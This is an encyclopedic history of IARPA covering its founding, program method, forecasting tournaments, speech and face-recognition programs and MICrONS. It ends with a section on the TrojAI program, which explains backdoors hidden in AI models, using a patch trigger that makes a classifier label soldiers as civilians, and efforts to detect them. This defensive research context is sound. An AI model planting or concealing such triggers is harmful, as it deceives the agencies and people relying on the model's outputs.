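# IARPA: history and artificial intelligence research of the US intelligence community's research agency

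## How IARPA was founded and how it runs research

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is a US government agency that pays universities, companies and laboratories to do high-risk research for the country's intelligence agencies. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which created it on the model of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. IARPA has no laboratories of its own and does not deploy equipment. It funds programs that last a few years each, on subjects that have included quantum computing, speech recognition, face recognition and the forecasting of political events. IARPA's *About Us* page now lists artificial intelligence, machine learning, quantum computing and synthetic biology as its main research areas.

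The US intelligence community consists of the government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with maps and satellite imagery. Investigators of the attacks of September 11, 2001 called for sweeping changes to the community, and Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to head the community and an Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to serve as the director's staff. ODNI opened on April 21, 2005. According to an ODNI fact sheet (2010), the DNI advises the president, manages the community's shared budget, the National Intelligence Program, and sets priorities for the agencies.

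The reform was mainly meant to get agencies to share information, but it also gave the intelligence community an office that could fund research for all of them. Steven Nixon, then ODNI's director for science and technology, explained the need for this in *Igniting a Technical Renaissance*, an October 2007 article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence. Agencies busy with the war on terrorism had to choose between current operations and long-term research, and they always chose operations. "You're always shooting at the closest wolf to the sled," Nixon said. The armed forces had addressed the same problem by placing DARPA, founded in 1958, outside the individual services, and ODNI wanted to do the same.

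### Founding, 2006 to 2008

Accounts of IARPA date its founding to either 2006 or 2007. ODNI authorized the agency in 2006, under the first DNI, John Negroponte, and in 2020 IARPA's website gave that year as the founding date. But the agency only took shape during 2007 and began operating that October, and IARPA now uses 2007.

ODNI formed IARPA by merging three existing research units: the NSA's Disruptive Technology Office, the NGA's National Technology Alliance and the CIA's Intelligence Technology Innovation Center. The Disruptive Technology Office was already modeled on DARPA. It began in 1998 as the Advanced Research and Development Activity and funded work on data mining, video processing and quantum computing, all of which IARPA later funded too. A former official put the office's spending at about $100 million a year in 2003, one of the few public indications of the size of what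 IARPA inherited.

Defense One's *The future of intelligence*, published in March 2008, describes how the merger nearly failed in Congress. Negroponte had argued in September 2006 that the community spent too much on large multi-year programs that yielded small improvements, and ODNI formally notified Congress of its plan in January 2007. Five months later, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence passed a bill that blocked it. Committee members suspected ODNI of taking research money away from the agencies. They also complained that ODNI had explained too little about how IARPA would operate, choose a director and get its discoveries to users.

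ODNI compromised by limiting IARPA's field of research and its funding, and by agreeing that the director would report to the intelligence community's chief technology officer, a post Nixon held by then. Congress let the plan go ahead in October 2007. Nixon maintained that IARPA "just consolidated funding that already existed", which seems somewhat inconsistent with Nixon's remark to AFCEA that ODNI would pull breakthrough research out of the agencies. ODNI's explanation was that the three merged units had always done research for the whole community, although they sat inside individual agencies, so the agencies kept their own research budgets.

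Nixon was IARPA's first acting director. Tim Murphy took over as acting director in June 2007 according to Defense One, or in August according to AFCEA. Lisa Porter became the first permanent director in 2008, chosen from more than 40 candidates. Porter, an applied physicist, had been a senior scientist at DARPA before running aeronautics research at NASA. The agency then had about 80 staff, and ODNI planned to double that number over the next few years, largely with scientists on loan from universities and national laboratories.

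### How a program runs

IARPA is organized around its program managers, government employees on limited terms who each propose, design and run research programs. According to ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity* page, IARPA will not start a program without both a good idea and an exceptional manager to lead it. Candidates for program manager must pitch a program when they apply, so IARPA usually gets the idea and the manager together.

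The pitch takes the form of answers to the Heilmeier questions, a list that the engineer George Heilmeier drew up as director of DARPA. As IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives them, they ask:

- What are you trying to do?
- How do people do it at present, and what are the limits of their methods?
- What is new about your approach, and why might it succeed now?
- What difference would success make?
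- How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the "mid-term and final exams"?

The last question matters most because it commits the manager to measurable targets before any money goes out. The questions are harder to answer than they seem. David Moehring, who later ran quantum computing programs at IARPA, recalled in Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* (2016) that Porter found his first pitch technically competent but wanted him to have more practice in managing work by milestones. Moehring revised the pitch and got the job.

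It is unclear how long a program manager can stay at IARPA. IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* describes limited terms and says a typical program lasts three to five years. An older ODNI job notice offered three years with up to two more. A more recent one offers two years with a possible third, but its job description still refers to terms of three to five years. If the shorter limit holds, few managers will see a program through from pitch to final test, and many did not under the longer limit. Managers take over programs from their predecessors, leave their own to successors they often help recruit, and rely on support contractors for knowledge of what happened before they arrived.

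An idea may first go through a "seedling", a small study that typically lasts nine to twelve months. Researchers can propose one at any time, according to a May 2017 briefing by IARPA (2017). One example in IARPA's *Seedling Information* concerned machine learning in which some training examples carry extra comments or comparisons, with the aim of reaching the same accuracy from less data.

If the director and deputy director approve a full program, the manager holds a Proposers' Day, where outside researchers can hear about the plan and criticise it. IARPA then publishes a broad agency announcement, its usual public call for proposals. IARPA does not set the number or size of awards in advance. American universities that bid must supply a letter showing that their officials consent, because an executive order requires this consent for any intelligence contract with an academic institution.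 Government laboratories and federally funded research centers cannot bid on programs because they may have privileged information.

The program manager leads a team of experts in reviewing the proposals. Jason Matheny, IARPA's director from 2015 to 2018, distrusted the usual practice of having experts meet in a room to do this. He said that the loudest or most senior person tends to prevail, and that anonymous proposals or a simple average of scores give better results, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017).

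The winning teams, which IARPA calls performers, then work in parallel on the same problem. This is the most distinctive part of the method. The fullest account of it is William Bonvillian's *IARPA*, a chapter in a book on the DARPA model, and the chapter draws heavily on information from Matheny. Many programs are tournaments in which every team pursues the same technical goals, judged by the same measures, through a series of phases. IARPA's best-known tournament, in forecasting, scored teams on how well they predicted world events. The manager talks to each team every two weeks, reads a written report from it every month and meets it in person every quarter. Every six months, IARPA's senior staff, outside reviewers and the agencies that might use the results decide whether each team, and the program itself, should continue. Typically at least one team loses its funding in each phase. IARPA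 pays out money one year at a time, which makes it easier to cut teams.

A separate group scores the teams' work, and IARPA has a chief of testing and evaluation who ensures that the tests follow good experimental and statistical practice. Testing takes up about a quarter of a program's budget. Matheny told Trajectory Magazine that it came to around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program, which would put the whole program at roughly $10 million a year. IARPA's total budget is secret.

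Matheny estimated that about 20 percent of programs, and as many as half of individual research efforts, ended without a solution. He said that a failure rate of only 10 percent would mean IARPA was choosing problems that were too easy. IARPA's stated policy accepts failure if the work was technically sound and the researchers documented it fully.

### Comparison with DARPA

Bonvillian calls IARPA a modified version of DARPA, which also uses most of the methods described above, including the Heilmeier questions, temporary managers, and competitive awards to outside teams. DARPA's programs also last three to five years on average, according to its *Our Research* page, and DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* describes two-year appointments that can be extended to four. According to Bonvillian, IARPA differs in its emphasis on parallel competition and independent testing.

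Neither IARPA nor DARPA has its own laboratories, though the mistaken claim that DARPA does still turns up. Defense One wrote in 2008 that IARPA, unlike DARPA, had no laboratories of its own. But DARPA states that it neither owns nor operates research labs, and that its performers do the work at their own facilities.

IARPA is much smaller than DARPA. In 2016 DARPA had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, and ran about 250 programs at once. Bonvillian counted about 25 program managers at IARPA. IARPA's 2017 briefing lists just over 50 named programs, including completed ones.

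Nobody outside government can compare the two agencies' budgets, because IARPA's has been secret since the beginning. DARPA publishes its budget, which was $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, with a request of $5.039 billion for 2027. Most IARPA research, however, is unclassified. Foreign teams can take part, and the teams it funds may publish their work, which had produced more than 2,000 journal articles according to the 2017 briefing. Some programs are classified, including ATHENA, for which the briefing gives little more than a name. DARPA also does both open and classified work.

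Both agencies award contracts and grants by competition. IARPA sometimes has another government body handle the contracting. For example, the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific issued IARPA's *Biointelligence and Biosecurity for the Intelligence Community Seedling Research Topics* under the ordinary federal procurement rules. IARPA can also use other transaction agreements, which fall outside most of those rules, and the trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that it did so for a new group of AI programs in 2026. Matheny told Bonvillian that about a third of IARPA's funding went to universities, a third to small firms, a sixth to large firms and a sixth to government laboratories and federally funded research centers. These laboratories and centers cannot bid on programs, so much of their share presumably pays for testing.

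The most important difference between DARPA and IARPA is who uses their results. DARPA works for the armed forces, which have large procurement budgets, their own laboratories and an industry that builds for them. Some of its inventions, especially in computing, also spread through the private market. IARPA works for the intelligence agencies, which have no comparable industrial base. In 2007 Nixon expected companies to benefit from this, reasoning that far more customers want to analyse huge data sets than want a stealth bomber. Ten years later Bonvillian found few commercial outlets for IARPA's research, citing its work on superconducting computers and on software for languages of little commercial interest. Nixon was right about the demand for data analysis, but IARPA had deliberately taken on many problems that companies were not working on.

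### Oversight by the DNI and Congress

The DNI controls IARPA through the budget and the priorities set for the whole community, but does not supervise it directly. IARPA's director at first reported to the chief technology officer, as ODNI had promised Congress. ODNI has since moved IARPA several times. It has placed IARPA in a Strategy and Engagement Directorate, in a Policy and Capabilities Directorate (according to an old ODNI job notice), and in an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies (according to the recent notice mentioned above). IARPA had four research offices for much of its history, but its *High-Risk High-Payoff Research* page now describes two, Analysis and Collection.

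The House and Senate intelligence committees are the main overseers in Congress. Each year they write a bill that authorizes spending and staff for the intelligence agencies, and they can attach conditions to it or, as in 2007, try to stop a project. The appropriations committees then provide the money. Most of the figures are in a classified annex called the Schedule of Authorizations. A U.S. Senate (2013) report on the fiscal 2014 bill lists $568.7 million and 855 positions for the account that covers ODNI's staff, and refers to further sums in the classified schedule. The bill lets money for advanced research and development remain available for a second year. The published part contains no separate figure for IARPA.

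Congress also commissioned an outside review by the National Commission for the Review of the Research and Development Programs of the intelligence community, whose members included sitting senators and representatives. The commission reported in 2013, and its unclassified report does not assess IARPA. The agency appears only in the list of briefings, for meetings on March 6 and November 28, 2012. Any assessment of it would have to be in material that remains secret.

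The commission concluded that the intelligence community had spent a decade on near-term research for immediate military needs, without agreeing on long-term goals. Agencies had trouble telling the commission how much they were spending on research. The law also did not clearly define the powers of ODNI's director of science and technology, whom the commission wanted to put in charge of a common strategy. ODNI had founded IARPA to counter short-term thinking, but five years later IARPA had evidently not changed the habits of the larger agencies. This is unsurprising, since it had only a few dozen managers and no authority over other agencies' research.

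### The transition problem

IARPA calls handing its results to an agency that will use them "transition". This has been the weak point of the design from the start, because IARPA deploys nothing itself. A program can meet every target and still change nothing if no agency has the money, staff or inclination to turn its prototype into a working system. The House committee raised the issue in 2007, and Nixon did not have a settled answer. The plan was for the agencies to field IARPA's inventions, as the armed services do with DARPA's, but Nixon also wondered about finding groups of early adopters eager to try new technology first.

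IARPA eventually began to involve its customers early. According to Bonvillian, representatives of the interested agencies take part in the original pitch, the review of proposals and the six-monthly reviews, and the parties usually draw up a transition plan in a program's second or third year. A chief of technology transition works full time on these handovers. Stacey Dixon, then the deputy director, told Trajectory Magazine that the agencies could also influence the measures IARPA uses to score its teams, so that a good score would reflect something they needed. Independent testing also helps, because an agency considering a new tool can look at results that the tool's makers did not produce.

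IARPA reports a high rate of success. Matheny told Bonvillian that 70 percent of programs past their midpoint had achieved at least one transition to an intelligence agency, and the IARPA briefing from the same year claims that government partners had received more than 70 percent of completed research. These are different measures, and both come from the agency itself. The first would count a program that had handed a single component to a single office. Neither shows whether the recipients put the technology into regular use or kept using it.

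A transition also doesn't mean that a program met its goals. Rob Rahmer, a former program manager, explained on the podcast episode IARPA's *Disbelief to Doubt* that agencies often take technology that has missed its final targets, because it may still be ten times better than what they have. This is a sensible way to run research, and it means that the failure rate Matheny gave probably understates how much of the work proves useful. That is hard to check from outside because, although test scores are often public, intelligence agencies usually don't disclose what they do with a tool after they receive it.

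## From forecasting tournaments to machine learning, 2008 to 2018

Quantum computing was the most prominent part of IARPA's research under Lisa Porter, its director from 2008 to 2012. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which follow the rules of quantum physics. Intelligence agencies were interested because a large one could greatly shorten the time needed to decipher encrypted messages. By 2009, IARPA was reportedly supplying a large share of the field's funding in the United States. *Science* magazine's breakthrough of 2010 was an IARPA-funded experiment in which physicists put a visible mechanical device into a quantum state. According to *Trajectory Magazine*, David Wineland shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for quantum computing research that IARPA funded.

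Peter Highnam succeeded Porter in 2012, and Jason Matheny took over in August 2015 and stayed until 2018. Highnam was known for warning program managers not to fund their "pet rocks". Before becoming director, Matheny managed IARPA's forecasting programs, one of which supported research that alerted US health officials to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Quantum research continued under both directors, and machine learning, in which software learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules, spread through much of the rest of the portfolio.

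The two main reasons were that the agencies were collecting far more recorded speech, imagery and text than their analysts could review, and that machine learning methods had begun to work. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from about 26 percent to about 15 percent, and similar networks were improving speech recognition at around the same time. IARPA was also well prepared to use these methods, because its programs already had the shared data and numerical scores that machine learning needs. The program that made IARPA well known, however, relied mainly on human judgment.

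### The forecasting tournament

IARPA launched Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) in 2010 to find out how accurately a crowd could predict world events and how best to combine its predictions. Researchers already knew that the average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than a single expert's, so ACE tested how much anyone could improve on a plain average. According to *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), IARPA set targets of beating that average by 20 percent in the first year, 30 in the second, 40 in the third and 50 in the fourth.

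Five teams entered. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* page lists the main contractors as Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. Each team recruited its own volunteers and sent a forecast on every open question to an independent evaluator every day. The evaluator compared the teams with one another and with a control group, whose forecasts it simply averaged. The intelligence community chose the questions, about 100 a year. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Others concerned oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe.

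The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which ran from September 2011 to April 2013 and covered 199 questions. The project began with 2,246 forecasters, who needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American, 83 percent were men, and their average age was 36. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, however well they did.

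IARPA scored forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0.8 probability of happening and a 0.2 probability of not happening. The score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if the event happens, and (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5 either way.

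Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p but reports q can expect a score of 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. For example, someone who believes 0.7 and reports it can expect a score of 0.42. Reporting 0.9 to seem more decisive raises the expected score to 0.50.

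The Good Judgment Project beat IARPA's fourth-year target in the first year. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method was 60 percent more accurate than the simple average of a control group and 40 percent more accurate than the other teams. The method's daily forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent 86.2 percent of the time. An official case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports a margin of about 70 percent over the benchmark. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives margins of 60 percent for the first year and 78 percent for the second, and leads of 30 to 70 percent over rival universities.

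These figures differ partly because they cover different years and comparison groups. The control group matters a good deal. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, found that a simple average of forecasts from the project's own untrained volunteers was more accurate than an outside control group, whom they describe as less able or less involved. Some of the project's lead over outsiders therefore came from recruiting better forecasters, but the lead was too large for recruitment alone to explain.

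IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year and paid for two more years of the Good Judgment Project, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. According to the official case study, the losing teams had struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters. Tetlock thought the rivals had the right expertise and blamed bad management. By 2015 the project had collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

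### Why the Good Judgment Project won

The project could explain its success unusually well because it ran experiments inside the tournament. It randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the project named its 60 best performers, about the top 2 percent, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

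Mellers and Ungar's 2014 paper gives the average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

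Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. Working in teams helped more than training did, but this comparison understates the effect of training because some of the "untrained" people had taken a different course the year before. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years.

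The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, though some experts had expected them to. This is good evidence of skill, because people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back. It is harder to tell how much of their later success came from ability and how much from effort or from working with other good forecasters. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how well the superforecasters would have done without the flattering label.

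Even good forecasters could be badly wrong. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals.

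The largest single gain came from arithmetic. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and collaboration with about 10 percent each, and the method of pooling forecasts with another 35 percent over a plain average. The method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then pushed the pooled probability away from 0.5, a step the researchers called extremizing. If p is the average forecast, the adjusted forecast is

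p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a sets the strength of the push. With a = 1 nothing changes. With a = 2, a forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Ungar and colleagues used values of 3 to 4 in the first year.

A crowd's forecast can reasonably be more confident than the average of its members' forecasts. Suppose half the crowd knows enough to say 0.9, and the other half knows nothing and says 0.5. The average is 0.7, which is too cautious because the second half has added no information. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds that random errors also pull the average towards the middle. The probability scale stops at 0 and 1, so a person who should say 0.9 can err much further downwards than upwards.

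The same reasoning implies that extremizing should not help when forecasters all have the same information, because their average leaves nothing out. Tetlock reported that the adjustment brought ordinary forecasters almost level with superforecasters in many cases but did little for the superforecasters, who shared what they knew. The project used earlier results to estimate how strongly to extremize, so this part of the winning method was a simple form of machine learning.

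### What the tournament did not prove

The best-known claim about ACE is that amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30 percent. It began with a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited classified results. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, traces the figure to a study that compared the Good Judgment Project's best pooling method with an intelligence community prediction market, which combined analysts' forecasts by letting them trade bets. When both groups used prediction markets, the volunteers and the analysts did about equally well. Much of the 30 percent therefore reflects better pooling, and the study did not test superforecasters separately. The result is still useful to intelligence agencies because it suggests that better pooling would improve their analysts' forecasts.

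The scoring was also flawed. IARPA averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question stayed open. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline closes early if the event occurs, so an early forecast counts for more when the event occurs than when it doesn't. Forecasters can therefore gain by reporting probabilities that are too high at first. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, can reward forecasters for reporting far higher probabilities than they believe. According to technicalities and colleagues, the flaw could also have influenced the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, but probably not the prediction markets, which used a different rule.

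It is less clear how much ACE changed the work of analysts. According to the official case study, many were reluctant to give numerical forecasts that someone could score. In 2015 the intelligence community did adopt a seven-step scale that ties phrases such as "very likely" to ranges of probability, but this may still be too coarse. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that even rounding superforecasters' estimates to the nearest 10 percent made them less accurate. IARPA (2017) released the project's data, so outside researchers can check findings like these, but not the classified comparison with analysts.

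### Adding machine forecasts

In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA tried to improve on ACE by giving the crowd help from computers. People can forecast a coup for which there is little data, while a statistical model can track hundreds of prices, which would tire a person. IARPA chose three teams, led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California, according to ExecutiveBiz's *IARPA Awards Contracts for Research on Human-Machine Geopolitical Forecasting Tech*.

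*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of SAGE, the Southern California system, that ran from April to November 2019 with 1,085 people and 398 questions. The control group of 538 saw no charts or machine forecasts. The team randomly divided the other 547 people into three groups. The first saw historical data, the second also saw a model's forecast, and the third could adjust the model as well. The models mostly extended past trends in a series of numbers, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 questions.

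SAGE's best pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best control method. IARPA lists this 10 percent improvement among the program's accomplishments. Benjamin and colleagues found that applying SAGE's pooling formula to the control group's forecasts would have produced 31 percent of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users brought this to 97 percent, and including the machine forecasts in the pool supplied only the remaining 3 percent.

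The average user with access to a machine model forecast no better than the average member of the control group. Skilled forecasters did benefit, especially on questions with charts. People rarely used the tools for adjusting the models. The competition showed that a hybrid system could beat a human one, but most of the advantage came from a larger crowd and a better way of pooling its forecasts. The program ended in May 2020, before language models that could read the news were widely available.

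### Babel

Babel responded more directly to the surplus of recordings. The task was to find a typed word or phrase in hours of recorded conversation, in languages with almost no training data. Commercial speech recognition at the time depended on thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which companies had little reason to collect for Zulu or Igbo. Mary Harper, who ran the program, gathered speech in 26 languages, including recordings from cellphones in crowded rooms. She wanted methods that could produce a working system for a new language within a week.

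IARPA gave the teams tens of hours of transcribed speech per language, and only about ten hours, or even three, in harder versions of the task. It scored them on a measure called term-weighted value, which is 1 minus the average, over all search terms, of

P(miss) + 999.9 × P(false alarm)

A perfect system scores 1, and a system that returns nothing scores 0. The score penalizes false alarms heavily because any given word is rare, so even a tiny error rate would give an analyst far too many useless results. The target was 0.3, which is less modest than it sounds because systems trained on so little speech often got around half the words wrong. They could still find a word because they stored several guesses for each stretch of sound, along with the probability of each.

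The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, tested the teams every year on a language they had not been told in advance: Vietnamese in 2013, then Tamil, Swahili and Georgian. The best systems passed the target, and by 2016 Raytheon BBN could build a Georgian system within the one-week limit. Babel therefore met its main goal of finding words in speech, though this is much easier than understanding a conversation. IARPA followed it with MATERIAL, a program to let English speakers search foreign-language documents and speech.

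### Janus and the surveillance objection

By 2014, face recognition worked reasonably well on passport-style photographs but poorly on people who had turned away from the camera or stood in bad light. IARPA began the Janus program that year to improve recognition in these harder cases. The teams had to recognize people in ordinary photographs and video, using all the images of a person together. The first public test set, from 2015, contained 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of 500 people. People marked the faces by hand because automatic detectors tended to miss faces at the difficult angles that IARPA cared about.

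Accuracy improved very quickly. When tuned to accept only 1 percent of mismatched pairs, the government's baseline software recognized about 41 percent of true matches on this set. By 2018, a neural network from the University of Oxford recognized about 97 percent at the same setting. Janus was only partly responsible, because companies and universities around the world were also improving face recognition. The program provided money and harder tests, and researchers far outside it used its data.

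The same success made Janus the most controversial of these programs. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the FBI and other agencies in 2019 for records on their use of face recognition, and the *Washington Post* reported on the resulting documents in March 2023. The documents showed that FBI and Pentagon officials had worked closely with the Janus researchers on software meant to identify people in footage from street cameras and drones. The improved software went into a search tool called Horus, which IARPA's partners made available to a Pentagon office that helps supply technology to police forces.

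The ACLU objects that such software lets a government track people in public without their knowledge or consent, and that no federal law specifically limits its use. The FBI says it uses face recognition responsibly and respects privacy. It testified to the House in June 2019 that it treats a match only as a lead for investigators, never as proof of identity. This is a sensible safeguard against arresting the wrong person, but it does not answer the ACLU's main objection, which is to software that identifies people correctly and so becomes stronger as accuracy improves.

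### MICrONS

Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) was the most ambitious of the machine learning programs and the least related to analysts' daily work. Neural networks are loosely based on decades-old ideas about the brain. IARPA wanted to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in detail, work out how its circuits learn, and use the findings to design better algorithms. Press reports in 2016 put the cost at $100 million. One consortium, which included Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, received a $21 million contract.

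The main results came from Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton University. Researchers at Baylor recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. The Allen Institute then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. Researchers at Princeton used machine learning to trace the cells from slice to slice. The finished map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, the connections between neurons.

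The teams published their findings in *Nature* on April 9, 2025, and the journal's news story called the map the largest and most detailed wiring diagram of a mammalian brain so far. The map is valuable chiefly because it shows both the neurons' connections and their activity. For example, the researchers found that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, even after accounting for the distance between them. However, people have had to correct the automatic tracing by hand, and they have done so thoroughly for only a small part of the map.

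The map has not yet led to a learning algorithm in general use. So far the benefit has mostly gone to neuroscience. Machine learning made the map possible, and one of the *Nature* papers describes a neural network that predicts how the mouse's neurons will respond to new videos. The closest result to the original goal came in 2019, when members of the Baylor group trained an image classifier to represent pictures somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does. It resisted noise and deliberate tampering better than an ordinary classifier, but it learned from recordings of neural activity and did not use the wiring diagram.

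## Growing AI work and tests of AI security, 2018 to mid-2025

Stacey Dixon, Matheny's former deputy, became director in 2018 but left the following summer for the second-highest post at the NGA. Catherine Cotell, the deputy director for research, ran IARPA until ODNI appointed Catherine Marsh that November, according to Strout (2019), in *Meet IARPA's new director*. Marsh, a specialist in power sources, had led the team that put lithium-ion batteries on NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers. She joined the CIA in 2001, was IARPA's deputy director from 2013 to 2015, and was later chief scientist of the CIA's science and technology directorate.

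IARPA introduced 27 programs under Marsh, according to ODNI's *DNI Haines Welcomes Dr. Richard Muller as IARPA Director* (2024). That is nearly a third of the roughly 90 in the agency's history. Rick Muller, a chemist who had managed quantum computing research at Sandia National Laboratories, became director in April 2024 and stayed until the end of 2025. IARPA's AI work grew under both Marsh, whose field was batteries, and Muller.

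### How much of the research was AI

AI was the most visible part of IARPA's work by the early 2020s, but the public record does not show that it was the largest. IARPA's *Our Programs* gives starting years for only 16 programs. The table below counts these programs as AI if their main intended product was software that learns from data, but not if they used machine learning only as a tool for something else. The table also corrects two of IARPA's dates. ACE began in 2010, not 2011, and TrojAI, a program on AI security, began in 2020, not 2015.

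| Start | AI programs | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | None | ACE (human forecasting), MQCO (quantum computing) |
| 2011 | Babel (speech), OSI (forecasts from public data) | HFGeo and SLICE (locating radio transmitters) |
| 2012 | None | Great Horned Owl (quiet drones), Sirius (training against cognitive bias) |
| 2014 | Janus (face recognition) | None |
| 2016 | None | SILMARILS (chemical detection), CREATE (group reasoning) |
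| 2017 | Fun GCAT (classifying DNA) | MAEGLIN (gas sensors) |
| 2018 | None | Little Horned Owl (small quiet drones) |
| 2019 | FELIX (detecting engineered organisms) | None |
| 2020 | TrojAI (AI security) | None |

Two of the eight programs that began from 2010 to 2012 were AI programs, as were four of the eight that began from 2014 to 2020. FELIX is hard to classify because it also involved laboratory methods. IARPA chose these 16 programs to advertise its successes, so the shares are only a rough guide to how much of its work was on AI. The list leaves out MATERIAL, for example, which was clearly an AI program.

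The count is much larger under a looser rule that includes anything that used or improved AI. In December 2020 IARPA named 13 such programs and five such prize competitions. These included RAVEN, which used machine learning to speed up the imaging of computer chips, and SHARP, which used it to predict people's intelligence scores. But the list omitted Babel, Janus and TrojAI. AI was more common in some research areas than in others. *Anticipatory Intelligence*, a 2020 IARPA page on forecasting research, lists 11 current and past programs, seven of which have machine learning or AI security among their subjects.

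Large projects outside AI continued throughout. HFGeo made it much easier to locate high-frequency radio transmitters, and SILMARILS detected traces of explosives on portable electronics. The Great Horned Owl drone generated electricity from gasoline or diesel so that it could fly quietly on electric power. Of the three programs IARPA announced between October 2024 and January 2025, only one, on disguising speakers' voices, was mainly about AI. The others were SOLSTICE, on solar power, and End-Gen, on radio signals. By number of publicly known programs, AI did not dominate IARPA's work before the agency announced five AI programs together for 2026.

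Outsiders cannot settle the question by counting programs. SLICE was classified, and although IARPA has since described it in general terms, the names of other programs may still be secret. IARPA also keeps its program budgets secret, so a count gives a small software project the same weight as a new aircraft. An ODNI spokesperson said that most of IARPA's unclassified programs become classified when they pass to the agencies, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Success and Failure*.

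### What TrojAI was for

The clearest change in this period was that IARPA funded research on whether the agencies could trust AI systems, through a program called TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence. Babel and Janus had built AI systems for analysts to use.

A Trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that someone has hidden in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could make it classify anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the model works normally on every picture without the patch.

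Few organizations train all their own models, and those that do rarely check all the training data. TrojAI therefore dealt with cases where an agency receives a finished model from someone else and cannot see how it was made. Researchers had to decide whether the model contained a Trojan, using either the model alone or the model and a few ordinary examples. IARPA announced the program in February 2019, began it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The fullest account is the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The program manager, researchers and testers helped write it, so it is partly a self-assessment, but it openly describes what failed.

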